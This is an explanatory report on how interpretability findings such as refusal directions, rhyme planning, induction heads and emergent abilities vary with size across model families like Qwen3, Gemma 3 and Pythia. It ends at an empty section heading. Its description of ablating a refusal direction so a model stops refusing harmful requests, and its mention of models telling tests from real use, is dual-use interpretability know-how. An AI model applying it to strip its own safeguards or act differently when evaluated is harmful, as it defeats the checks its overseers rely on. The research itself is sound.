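# How safety-relevant internal mechanisms change with size within one family of language models

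## What is measured when models of different sizes are compared inside

Developers usually release language models in families of several sizes built with a similar recipe. Size means the number of parameters, the numbers that training sets. The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, released its Qwen3 family at 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion (B) parameters, alongside two models of a different design. The models of one family, ordered by parameter count, form a size ladder. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, use these ladders to study how a model's internal machinery changes with size. Some of that machinery is relevant to safety, such as the parts that make a model refuse a harmful request or distinguish a test from real use. Most published comparisons use open models of 0.5B to 70B, so applying their findings to the largest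 commercial systems is extrapolation.

Suppose that, when writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, a 14B model shows signs of having the last word ready in advance and a 1B model from the same family does not. The small model may have no mechanism for planning, it may have one that is too weak to change what it writes, or it may hold the plan somewhere that nobody looked. It is also possible that the developer trained the two models differently and that size had little to do with the result. Published findings are less clear-cut than this example. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that Qwen3 models of 8B and 14B represent a rhyme ahead of time but do little to fit the rest of the line to it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that the small open models it covers choose the rhyme only at the point of output.

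### The residual stream and directions in it

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next one. Almost every current language model is a transformer: a stack of layers in which each token position has a running vector, a long list of numbers, that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

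hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ is the vector after layer k. Attn is attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and h′ₖ is the vector after attention adds its output. MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single position. The equation leaves out a rescaling step. In the fragment "Someone who handles financial records is", the vector at "is" initially encodes little more than that word. By the later layers, it can also carry information about the next noun, "accountant". The vector's values on a particular input are the model's activations.

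A direction is a vector in the residual stream along which activations vary with some concept. One simple way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects n₊ texts that have a property and n₋ texts that lack it, runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = (1/n₊) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x⁻)

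When d is computed from harmful and harmless requests, it is only a candidate for a refusal direction, because it reflects every systematic difference between the two sets. If the harmful requests are also shorter, d will partly encode length. Even if a direction does control refusal, it may not be the only one. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may contain other, undiscovered representations of the same concept.

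### Probes show presence, interventions test use

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations labelled for some property, such as whether a statement is true. It scores the property with a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b. A probe for truth might score activations from "Paris is in France" high and those from "Paris is in Spain" low. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation.

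A high AUROC shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, because later layers may not depend on what a probe can read. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task needs no planning. If probe scores rise with model size, the property has become easier to read from the activations, but the way the models produce their output may not have changed.

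To test use, a researcher has to change the activations during a run and see whether the behaviour changes. Steering does this by adding a direction:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the concept. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the Qwen team on its own interpretability tools, contains a plain case. A model received a prompt in English and mixed Chinese into its answer. The team found a strongly active direction for Chinese text, suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. (What counts as an equal α in two models of different size is a problem of its own.)

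Ablation removes a component or direction instead. If u is the direction d scaled to length one, the operation is

h′ = h − (u·h)u

which deletes whatever the activations contain along u and leaves the rest alone. A model that stops refusing harmful requests after this operation depended on that direction to refuse. Steering and ablation answer different questions, because adding a direction may be enough to produce a behaviour that the model normally produces by some other route.

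Interventions can also mislead. A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction may disrupt its output, so an intervention's effect should be compared with that of a random one. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off random features (the units described below), performance sometimes fell, but amplifying random features did not raise it. An ablation with no effect is also hard to interpret, because another part of the model may have compensated for the ablated part.

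### Features, transcoders and circuits

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units of explanation. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network that re-expresses the activations through a much larger set of features, with only a few active at any moment. Ideally each feature responds to one concept, such as "accountant". An auxiliary network that reproduces its own input in this way is a sparse autoencoder. A transcoder imitates one of the model's MLP blocks, predicting the block's output from its input:

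z = f(W₁h + b₁),  y ≈ W₂z + b₂

The block takes input h and produces output y, and z is the list of feature activations, almost all of them zero. Training rewards close imitation of the block's output and reduces the number of active features. To learn what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and at the words it makes more or less likely.

A circuit is the set of components or features, and the links between them, that produces a given behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen traced one in Qwen3-14B for the sentence about financial records. Features for "accountant" activate features that favour "an" over "a", and the model writes "an". Each link's weight is the amount by which one feature directly raises another's activation. The calculation holds the model's attention pattern fixed, so the circuit doesn't explain why the model attended to some words and not others.

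Features belong to the transcoder, an auxiliary network that approximates the model's computation. If no planning feature turns up in a 1B model, the model may have none, or the transcoder may not have captured it. A positive finding confirmed by an intervention is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one, which affects every claim that a small model lacks some mechanism.

### What size can change

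A mechanism is an internal representation together with the computation that uses it to affect the output. Model size may determine whether a mechanism is present, which researchers can test by checking whether an intervention changes behaviour more than a random one does. Size may also change the mechanism's strength, such as how much the same ablation changes the output. Finally, size may change where the mechanism is located and what form it takes, such as the layer at which a refusal direction works best or whether one direction is enough to capture refusal.

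A model can have one of these properties without another. Hanna and Ameisen found planning features even in Qwen3 models that often failed the planning task, so a researcher who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that those models had none.

The residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B holds 2,048 numbers and that of Qwen3-8B holds 4,096, so researchers cannot directly compare a direction in one with a direction in the other. Instead, they compare what the directions do, or learn a mapping between the two spaces. To compare locations, they use relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers. By this measure, layer 14 of 28 in the smallest Qwen3 model corresponds to layer 32 of 64 in the 32B model.

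Four broad patterns are possible along a ladder:

- A jump, where intervention finds nothing below some size and a working mechanism above it.
- Steady growth, where the mechanism exists in small models and strengthens from one size to the next.
- Reorganisation, where the behaviour persists but its machinery moves to other layers or takes another form, for example several directions in place of one.
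- No trend, where the sizes look alike or differ in no consistent order.

The model sizes in existing families are too far apart to distinguish these patterns reliably. Each Qwen3 model has between 1.75 and 2.8 times as many parameters as the next smaller one. A mechanism that strengthens smoothly but quickly between two adjacent sizes will look as if it switched on suddenly, and six sizes are too few to rule this out. Reorganisation is also easy to miss, because if a researcher looks for the small model's mechanism at the same relative depth in a larger model, a mechanism that has moved will appear to have weakened.

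### Why a size ladder is not a controlled experiment

Comparing models of different sizes within a family never fully isolates the effect of parameter count, because a bigger model needs more layers, wider layers or both, and developers also change other things.

Pythia comes closest to a family in which only size varies. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained its eight models, from 70M to 12B parameters, with the same batch size and on the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each. But the learning rate falls roughly eightfold from the smallest model to the largest, and depth does not rise steadily. The 410M and 1.4B models have 24 layers, while the 1B model has 16. A mechanism that needs many successive steps could well be weaker in the 1B model for that reason alone.

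Biderman and colleagues also saved 154 snapshots of each model during training. They found that in models of 2.8B parameters and above, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. The smaller models largely lacked this correlation. Comparing the finished models would therefore show a difference between sizes that comparing them shortly before that point would not. The Pythia models are old, small by current standards and not trained as assistants, so they are of little use for studying refusal.

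Newer model families show more interesting behaviour, but their sizes are less well controlled for comparison. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 28 layers for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, 36 for 4B and 8B, 40 for 14B and 64 for 32B, so some increases in size add only width, while the step from 14B to 32B adds 24 layers. All sizes share a pretraining corpus of about 36 trillion tokens. After pretraining, however, the Qwen team used distillation to train the five smaller models, but not the 32B model, to imitate larger Qwen3 models. A change between 14B and 32B could therefore come from size, depth or the different training method. The preceding family, Qwen2.5, has sizes up to 72B and also appears often in interpretability work.

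*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Google used distillation to pretrain every size of Gemma 3. That is more uniform, but a 1B model that learned from a stronger model's predictions may contain things it would not develop from raw text, so it is unclear what the small models represent. The amount of training data also varies, but not in proportion to size. Google's model card for the smallest version, *gemma-3-270m*, gives the token counts below; the ratios use the nominal model sizes.

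| Gemma 3 model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Image input | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 6 trillion | about 22,000 | no | 32K |
| 1B | 2 trillion | 2,000 | no | 32K |
| 4B | 4 trillion | 1,000 | yes | 128K |
| 12B | 12 trillion | 1,000 | yes | 128K |
| 27B | 14 trillion | about 520 | yes | 128K |

Besides having more parameters, the 4B model was trained on twice as much data as the 1B model, handles images, and has a context window four times as long. Any of these differences might explain why a mechanism appears in the 4B model but not in the 1B model.

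Meta's Llama family has the opposite problem at its lower end, where the models are not independent of each other. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (removing parts of it) and then training what remained on the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. If the 1B and 8B models share a mechanism, the smaller one may have inherited it, so the similarity is weak evidence about what a 1B model would learn from scratch.

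Finally, each size is usually trained only once. Models of the same size trained with different random seeds also differ internally, so without repeated runs a researcher cannot tell whether two sizes differ more than two seeds do. *PolyPythias* (2025) is an exception, adding 45 runs to give five of the Pythia sizes ten seeds each. The Qwen, Gemma and Llama releases include nothing comparable.

### Tools that cover a whole ladder

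Training transcoders for every layer of every size takes a lot of compute, so most model families don't have them. The fullest set is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released on 19 December 2025. Its technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B. The release includes a wider range of settings at four relative depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85%), which makes corresponding layers easier to compare across sizes. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data. In its announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind justifies full coverage by the need to study behaviours that appear only at scale.

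The standard feature sets have the same number of features at every model size, either 16,000 or 256,000 per layer, although the larger models have wider residual streams to describe. This could partly explain why the number of features for a concept differs between the 1B and 27B models. The cross-layer transcoders, which follow computations spread over several layers, exist only for the 270M and 1B models.

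For Qwen3, transcoders are available for the five models from 0.6B to 14B. The Qwen team distilled all five from larger models, so comparisons among them at least avoid the change of training method at 32B. Hanna and Ameisen used these transcoders and could include the 32B model only in tests of behaviour. *Qwen-Scope* added sparse autoencoders for seven models in 2026, but these models span two generations, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and cover only two of the six standard Qwen3 sizes. The tools also lag behind new model releases. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) has already introduced the successor to the family that Gemma Scope 2 covers. Circuit studies of open models above 8B remain rare.

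## The case that mechanisms appear abruptly

Some mechanisms need several parts that do little on their own, so a model missing one part has little or none of the mechanism. If only the larger models in a family have all the parts, the mechanism will appear only in those models, and studying the smaller ones would give no warning of it. There is good evidence that simple mechanisms can appear abruptly, but most of it comes from observing models during training rather than comparing finished models of different sizes.

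### Induction heads

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads that work in parallel. At every token position, a head gives a weight to each position up to that point and brings in information from those with high weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

An induction head continues text that repeats. If "Anna Petrov" occurs early in a document, the head makes "Petrov" more likely the next time "Anna" comes up. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain that this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Petrov" holds a record that "Anna" came before. At the second "Anna", the later head uses that record to find "Petrov" and raises its probability.

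Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13B parameters. In standard models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by how much lower their prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training at almost every size. One-layer models never formed induction heads and hardly improved.

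The team also changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the preceding token. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. Barez and colleagues explain that this experiment is valuable because it intervened on the formation of the mechanism, whereas ablating a head in a trained model shows only that the trained model needs it.

The jump, then, happens during training. The only size threshold is between one layer and two, and every model in the current families is far past it. There is also less evidence for the large models, because Olsson and colleagues had one training run of each, with about 15 snapshots per run and no full set of ablations.

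Later work suggests that mechanisms don't always appear in a single sudden event. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three models of about 1B active parameters and found most of the final induction heads in place within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their weight on the first token regardless of the text, spread gradually in two of the models, but in the third they went from 7% to 70% of all heads between neighbouring checkpoints (saved snapshots of the model). The models differed in training data and architecture, so the same mechanism can appear abruptly under one recipe and gradually under another. Xu also found that the induction ability persisted even though the set of induction heads at formation overlapped with the final set by only about a third.

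### Why necessary parts produce a jump

In very small networks, some mechanisms provably cannot exist below a certain size. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) shows that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do what induction heads do. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) found an exact limit for the related problem of parity, which is determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A single attention layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, however wide the layer is.

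The proof expresses the layer's decision as the sign of a polynomial. Each term is a product of k factors, and each factor depends on at most one input bit, so no term depends on all k + 1 bits. Flipping a bit that a term doesn't depend on changes the parity but not the term. Every term therefore cancels when the polynomial is summed over all inputs with a minus sign for the odd ones, and the total is zero. If the layer always answered correctly, the total would be above zero. Extra width changes the factors but not their number, so it cannot help. These results cover one attention layer with no MLP, and they don't locate any threshold in a model with dozens of layers.

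Accuracy can jump during training even when the model has ample capacity. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models to match an image to a label given earlier in the same sequence. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time, then rose quickly to 99.99%. To see why, they fixed parts of the circuit in their finished state from the start of training and watched the rest develop. They identified three subcircuits, which carry information forward from the previous token, match the current item to an earlier one, and copy the label to the output. Each improved smoothly when the other two were already in place, so the sudden change came from learning all three together.

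A simplified version of their toy model has one number for each part. Suppose performance depends on the product abc, which should equal 1. Training then changes a at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc) · bc

and changes b and c in the same way. If all three start at 0.1, bc is 0.01 and a barely moves. As the numbers grow they speed each other up, and the product shoots upwards after a long plateau. If b and c are 1 from the start, a begins to move 90 times faster and approaches its target smoothly. The whole can therefore appear suddenly while every part grows gradually. This weakens the claim that such jumps come without warning, since a researcher who knew which parts to measure could see them developing.

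### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the idea that abilities also jump with model size. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists more than 20 examples. GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until it reached 13B parameters. Accuracy at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences stayed at chance in GPT-3 at 175B and rose above chance only in Google's PaLM at 540B.

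Wei and colleagues suggested that a task needing a certain number of sequential steps may require a model with at least about that many layers, which is similar to the argument from necessary parts. But they warned that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. In their own list, above-chance results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, first appeared at 175B in GPT-3, 280B in Gopher and 70B in Chinchilla (on different subsets of topics). They also did not look inside the models, and an all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look like a jump. Their examples show that behaviour can change sharply with size within a model family, but not that a mechanism does.

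### Ten runs at each size

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links jumps during training to model size and to a change inside the model. It uses the ten-seed *PolyPythias* runs at 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters. The seed sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data.

In one task, copying, the prompt gives a string and then repeats it without its last token, which the model has to supply. The researchers counted a run as successful if the correct token was its top prediction at the end of training. For each successful run, they then looked for the first checkpoint where the correct token was the top prediction. All ten runs succeeded at 160M and 410M, but some failed at smaller sizes. Successful runs of the same size first made the correct prediction at very different points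 in training, though larger models did so earlier on average.

The probability of the correct token stayed very low until one checkpoint and was much higher at the next. Probability is continuous, so pass/fail scoring did not cause the jump. But for most of training, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a smooth rise between two checkpoints would also look like a jump.

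To test what had changed, the team ran the prompt through the checkpoint just after the jump and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then ran it through the checkpoint just before the jump, replacing one head's pattern with the later version. A head's output is SV, where S contains the attention weights and V the information available at each position. The patched head computes S′V, with S′ from the later checkpoint and V from the earlier one. The team ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Patching the top 16 together restored most of the later checkpoint's performance, and patching fewer restored less. Two of the 16 had changed from nearly uniform patterns to clear ones, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to copy, which matches the two heads of an induction circuit.

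This is the best evidence for the abrupt view in real language models, because it identifies the missing part and shows that supplying it is enough. It also shows how near the earlier checkpoint was to success. Everything except the attention patterns came from a model that failed the task. (The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the test doesn't show that the model could succeed only through those heads.)

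The same pattern appeared when models had to complete a word seen earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or work out from a sentence about Mary and John that John was giving something to Mary. Most runs at around 124M parameters failed the Mary and John task.

However, each of these results comes from a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts on the 410M models, the jumps came at different times. An average over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually than the curve for any one of them, even if every curve were a clean step. The sets of 16 heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random choices, and by only 7% in one run.

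To study why size helps, the researchers trained small transformers on artificial tasks with known correct attention patterns. In one task, each output bit was the parity of three bits out of 16. The error fell in sudden drops, and in the one they examined, two attention heads began to focus on the right inputs for one output bit. With 32 input bits, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 training steps except the simplest patterns. When the researchers biased the attention weights towards the correct pattern, the models learned almost at once, so the difficulty was in finding the pattern.

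More heads made the parity task easier, even at a fixed total width. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently. If so, the chance of success would rise smoothly with the number of heads. If each head had a 2% chance of finding the pattern, the chance that at least one of H heads finds it would be 1 − 0.98ᴴ, which is 15% for 8 heads, 48% for 32 and 92% for 128. Extra layers made the task harder, so how a model gets its additional parameters also matters.

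### Two clusters of runs

Ten runs per size are too few to show how outcomes are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the results fell into a cluster of failures and a cluster of successes. As the models got bigger, the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success, but the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually.

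On a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose scores jumped at a certain size and another whose scores rose in nearly a straight line, with the same data and settings. Over one range of widths, average accuracy fell as the models grew because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs were still improving.

The addition experiment had a real threshold. Highly successful runs first appeared abruptly when the models reached three layers, or two heads per layer. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone with one run per size would probably have placed it too high. The two clusters also remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

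Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so the team instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued training on a mix of 90% news text and 10% MMLU questions. The 80 restarts split into two clusters. One scored near 0% because the models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. Restarts of the 1.5B model consistently scored around 25% or above. General training loss did not split into clusters, so a developer could not use it to tell which runs had acquired the skill. The experiment is weak evidence about how much two full training runs would differ, because it mostly concerns an answer format and the restarts share nearly all their initial parameters.

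In their grammar experiment, they trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct rule of English and a simpler wrong one. Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that separate the two rules, and few of them applied either rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Greater size made the models more consistent in applying a rule, but the random seed still affected which rule they learned.

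### What one run per size can show

Suppose the chance that a training run produces some mechanism is 0.1 at the smallest of three sizes, 0.4 at the middle one and 0.9 at the largest. A developer trains each size once. If the runs are independent, the possible results are:

| Small, middle, large | Probability |
|---|---|
| absent, absent, present | 48.6% |
| absent, present, present | 32.4% |
| absent at all three | 5.4% |
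| present at all three | 3.6% |
| any other order | 10.0% |

The family shows a clean jump in 81% of cases, even though the underlying chance rises gradually. The jump may come at either of two places, so two developers using the same recipe could report different thresholds. A mechanism with a true threshold, impossible at the two smaller sizes and certain at the largest, would always give the result in the first row. One run per size cannot distinguish a true threshold from a gradual rise in the chance.

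Qwen, Gemma and Llama are all families of this kind. A working mechanism in a 4B model shows that 4B parameters can be enough under that recipe, but if the mechanism is missing, another 4B run might still have had it. The same doubt applies to a reported jump in factual recall within Qwen2.5. Ten runs per size are much better than one but still leave a wide margin of error. If each run at a given size had a 75% chance of developing the mechanism, all ten would develop it about 6% of the time.

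The random seed affects some measures more than others. *PolyPythias* reports that average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, with only two outlying runs, both at 410M. Probes for linguistic properties such as parts of speech also gave similar results across seeds. Agreement between seeds on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Seeds plausibly matter most for mechanisms that a model of a given size can only just learn. If so, frontier models would have their own borderline mechanisms, more complex than copying, but this extrapolates from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

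None of these studies tested refusal, planning, deception or evaluation awareness, so the case for abrupt appearance extends to those mechanisms only by analogy. The analogy is weaker for refusal, because developers train it directly with many examples and a model does not have to learn it by chance. Planning a rhyme is more like an induction circuit, because it needs both a representation of the later word and a connection that uses it. It is not known whether either mechanism varies between seeds. Testing this would require training several models of the same size as assistants, each from a different seed, and applying the same intervention to each.

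## The case that mechanisms grow gradually

On the gradual view, small models already contain weaker versions of most of the mechanisms found in larger models of the same family. Test scores jump because many tests count only complete success, while the underlying quantities change steadily enough to extrapolate. If this is right, a researcher who measured the right quantity in a 1B model could see a mechanism developing well before it changed a larger model's behavior.

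### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most reported jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability pᴸ. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

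| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Per-token accuracy rises by less than a fifth between the second row and the last, while the exact-match score rises more than fivefold. The model in the first row would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. The average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls linearly as p rises.

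The argument holds only if p changes smoothly with size. Schaeffer and colleagues infer this from scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss (its average prediction error) falls as a power of its parameter count N. If the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative, then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which has no jumps.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using four GPT-3 models from 350M to 175B parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy seemed to jump suddenly as the models grew. When the same outputs were rescored by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct, performance improved smoothly. A larger test set also showed that even the smallest model was above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two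 all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

Multiple-choice accuracy hides progress in a different way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a model whose probability for the correct option rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question. Its accuracy can stay at zero if one wrong option remains slightly more likely. For Google's LaMDA models, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

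Errors on different tokens aren't really independent. If a model tends to get either every token right or every token wrong, its exact-match score stays close to its per-token accuracy p, so the metric distorts little and can't explain much of a jump. A smoother score isn't always better. If the correct sum is 9,146, a per-digit score rates 9,147 and 1,146 equally, although the second is off by 8,000. If an attack on a computer system needs ten correct steps, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for safety, even though it gives less warning.

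### Jumps that finer scoring does not remove

When the answer is a single token, L is 1 and the exact-match score averages p. A jump in the probability of that token is therefore a real change in the model's output. Baherwani and colleagues found such jumps between neighbouring checkpoints in their copying experiment. The two clusters of runs that Zhao and colleagues found also remain under finer scoring.

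*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that the metric argument also fails on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only once a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The evidence on the Brier score is therefore mixed, because switching to this score removed the jumps on LaMDA's tasks but not on these exams.

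A defender of the gradual view can reply that a model's output is still a poor guide to how its mechanisms grow. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes a small transformer learning to add up neighbouring numbers in a sequence. Its loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but its attention pattern had been improving gradually before the drop. Singh and colleagues' work on the parts of an induction circuit supports the same conclusion. Both experiments followed toy models during training, so finding out whether mechanisms also grow gradually with model size requires comparing circuits in finished models of different sizes.

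### Circuits across the Pythia sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, made the main comparison of this kind. They looked for circuits in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters at many points in training, and tested behaviour alone up to 12B. They used four simple tasks:

- Indirect object identification: completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
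- Gendered pronouns: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.
- Greater-than: giving a war that began in 1732 a later end year.
- Subject-verb agreement: choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything outside it. Only for the first task did they test whether models used the same algorithm, and only in models from 160M to 2.8B, because the 70M model never learned the task. The algorithm has three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this information to turn attention away from "John". A third group copies "Mary" to the output or makes "John" less likely.

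For each step of the algorithm, the team disabled the heads of the expected type and divided the effect by that of disabling all the heads that could have influenced the step. These ratios were generally above 50% at every size, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. "The same algorithm" therefore means that the same types of head, connected in the same order, account for most of the effect. Heads of no known type may still contribute substantially, and individual heads may differ between models. The 160M model, for example, lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect the repeated name.

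The types of head also appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and the heads that copy the name formed between 2 and 8 billion. Above a certain size, extra parameters did not make learning faster. On the John and Mary task, the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the pace of the 160M model, while those from 410M to 2.8B were quickest. (Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned to copy earlier, but their largest had 410M parameters.)

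Circuits tended to contain more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for both the indirect-object and verb-agreement tasks, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. With six model sizes, a correlation as strong as 0.6 would arise by chance about one time in five. Tigges and colleagues interpret the trend as more heads sharing the same roles.

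These results are better evidence for continuity between sizes than for growth. All but the smallest model performed about equally well by the end, so the larger ones had little need for a stronger or new mechanism. The researchers expect that harder tasks, which small models can't solve and which allow more kinds of solution, may show different trends.

### What later comparisons have added

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduced a more formal test of whether two models use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva made variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. If two models share an algorithm, one model's internal representations should resemble the other's about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. On indirect object identification, the score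 for this similarity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent under the test. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Sun and Toneva used the circuits from the earlier work to decide which components to alter.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides direct evidence of growth. Each prompt contains twelve sentences, each followed by its category label, and then a new sentence for the model to label. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 1 nat means that the model assigns the correct label about 2.7 times the probability of the wrong one.

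One study removed the attention heads in the upper half of four Qwen3 base models, one at a time. Removing some heads, called readers, lowered the margin, and removing others, called brakes, raised it. The study traced the circuit in detail in the 4B model, where readers find the examples that match the new sentence and copy their labels.

The researchers also swapped meaningful labels, so that sentences about animals were labeled "food" and vice versa. This separates the influence of the examples from the influence of the labels' ordinary meanings.

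| Quantity, in nats | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed effect of removing readers | −2.08 | −2.60 | −4.69 | −5.94 |
| Summed effect of removing brakes | +0.82 | +1.21 | +3.76 | +3.27 |
| Influence of the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Influence of word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Margin with swapped labels | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |

The last row is the influence of the examples minus that of word meaning. Earlier behavioural tests suggested that only large models follow swapped labels. In Qwen3, both influences grow with each step up in size, and the model begins to follow the examples once their influence exceeds that of word meaning. A pass/fail test would show this as a new ability, although the underlying mechanism had only become stronger.

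Some parts of the circuit did not grow. The brakes weakened slightly from 4B to 8B, and a direction that signals a repeated label had a causal effect at every size, but that effect did not rise or fall steadily with size. Gao and Gao tested 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the two larger ones, so part of the increase in the summed effects may come from counting more heads. The training recipe also matters. OLMo-2 1B, which is from another family, never developed readers, although the smaller Qwen3-0.6B has them.

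Other work has made circuit size harder to interpret. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from Pythia models with 70M to 1.4B parameters. Repeated searches of the same model returned different sets of connections that carried out the same computation, so the number of components depends partly on the search. According to *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), induction uses 11 of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M but only 3 of the 128 in Pythia-1B. Shared components are also weak evidence, because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits overlap at this level even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions.

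*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) provides a counterexample within Pythia. It used a probe to read which item in a prompt belonged with the item being asked about. The probe ended near chance at 160M and 410M but reached 0.65 to 0.71 at 1B and above, with little difference among the larger models. It read only one fixed middle layer, so the smaller models may hold the information elsewhere.

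### How small steps add up to a smooth curve

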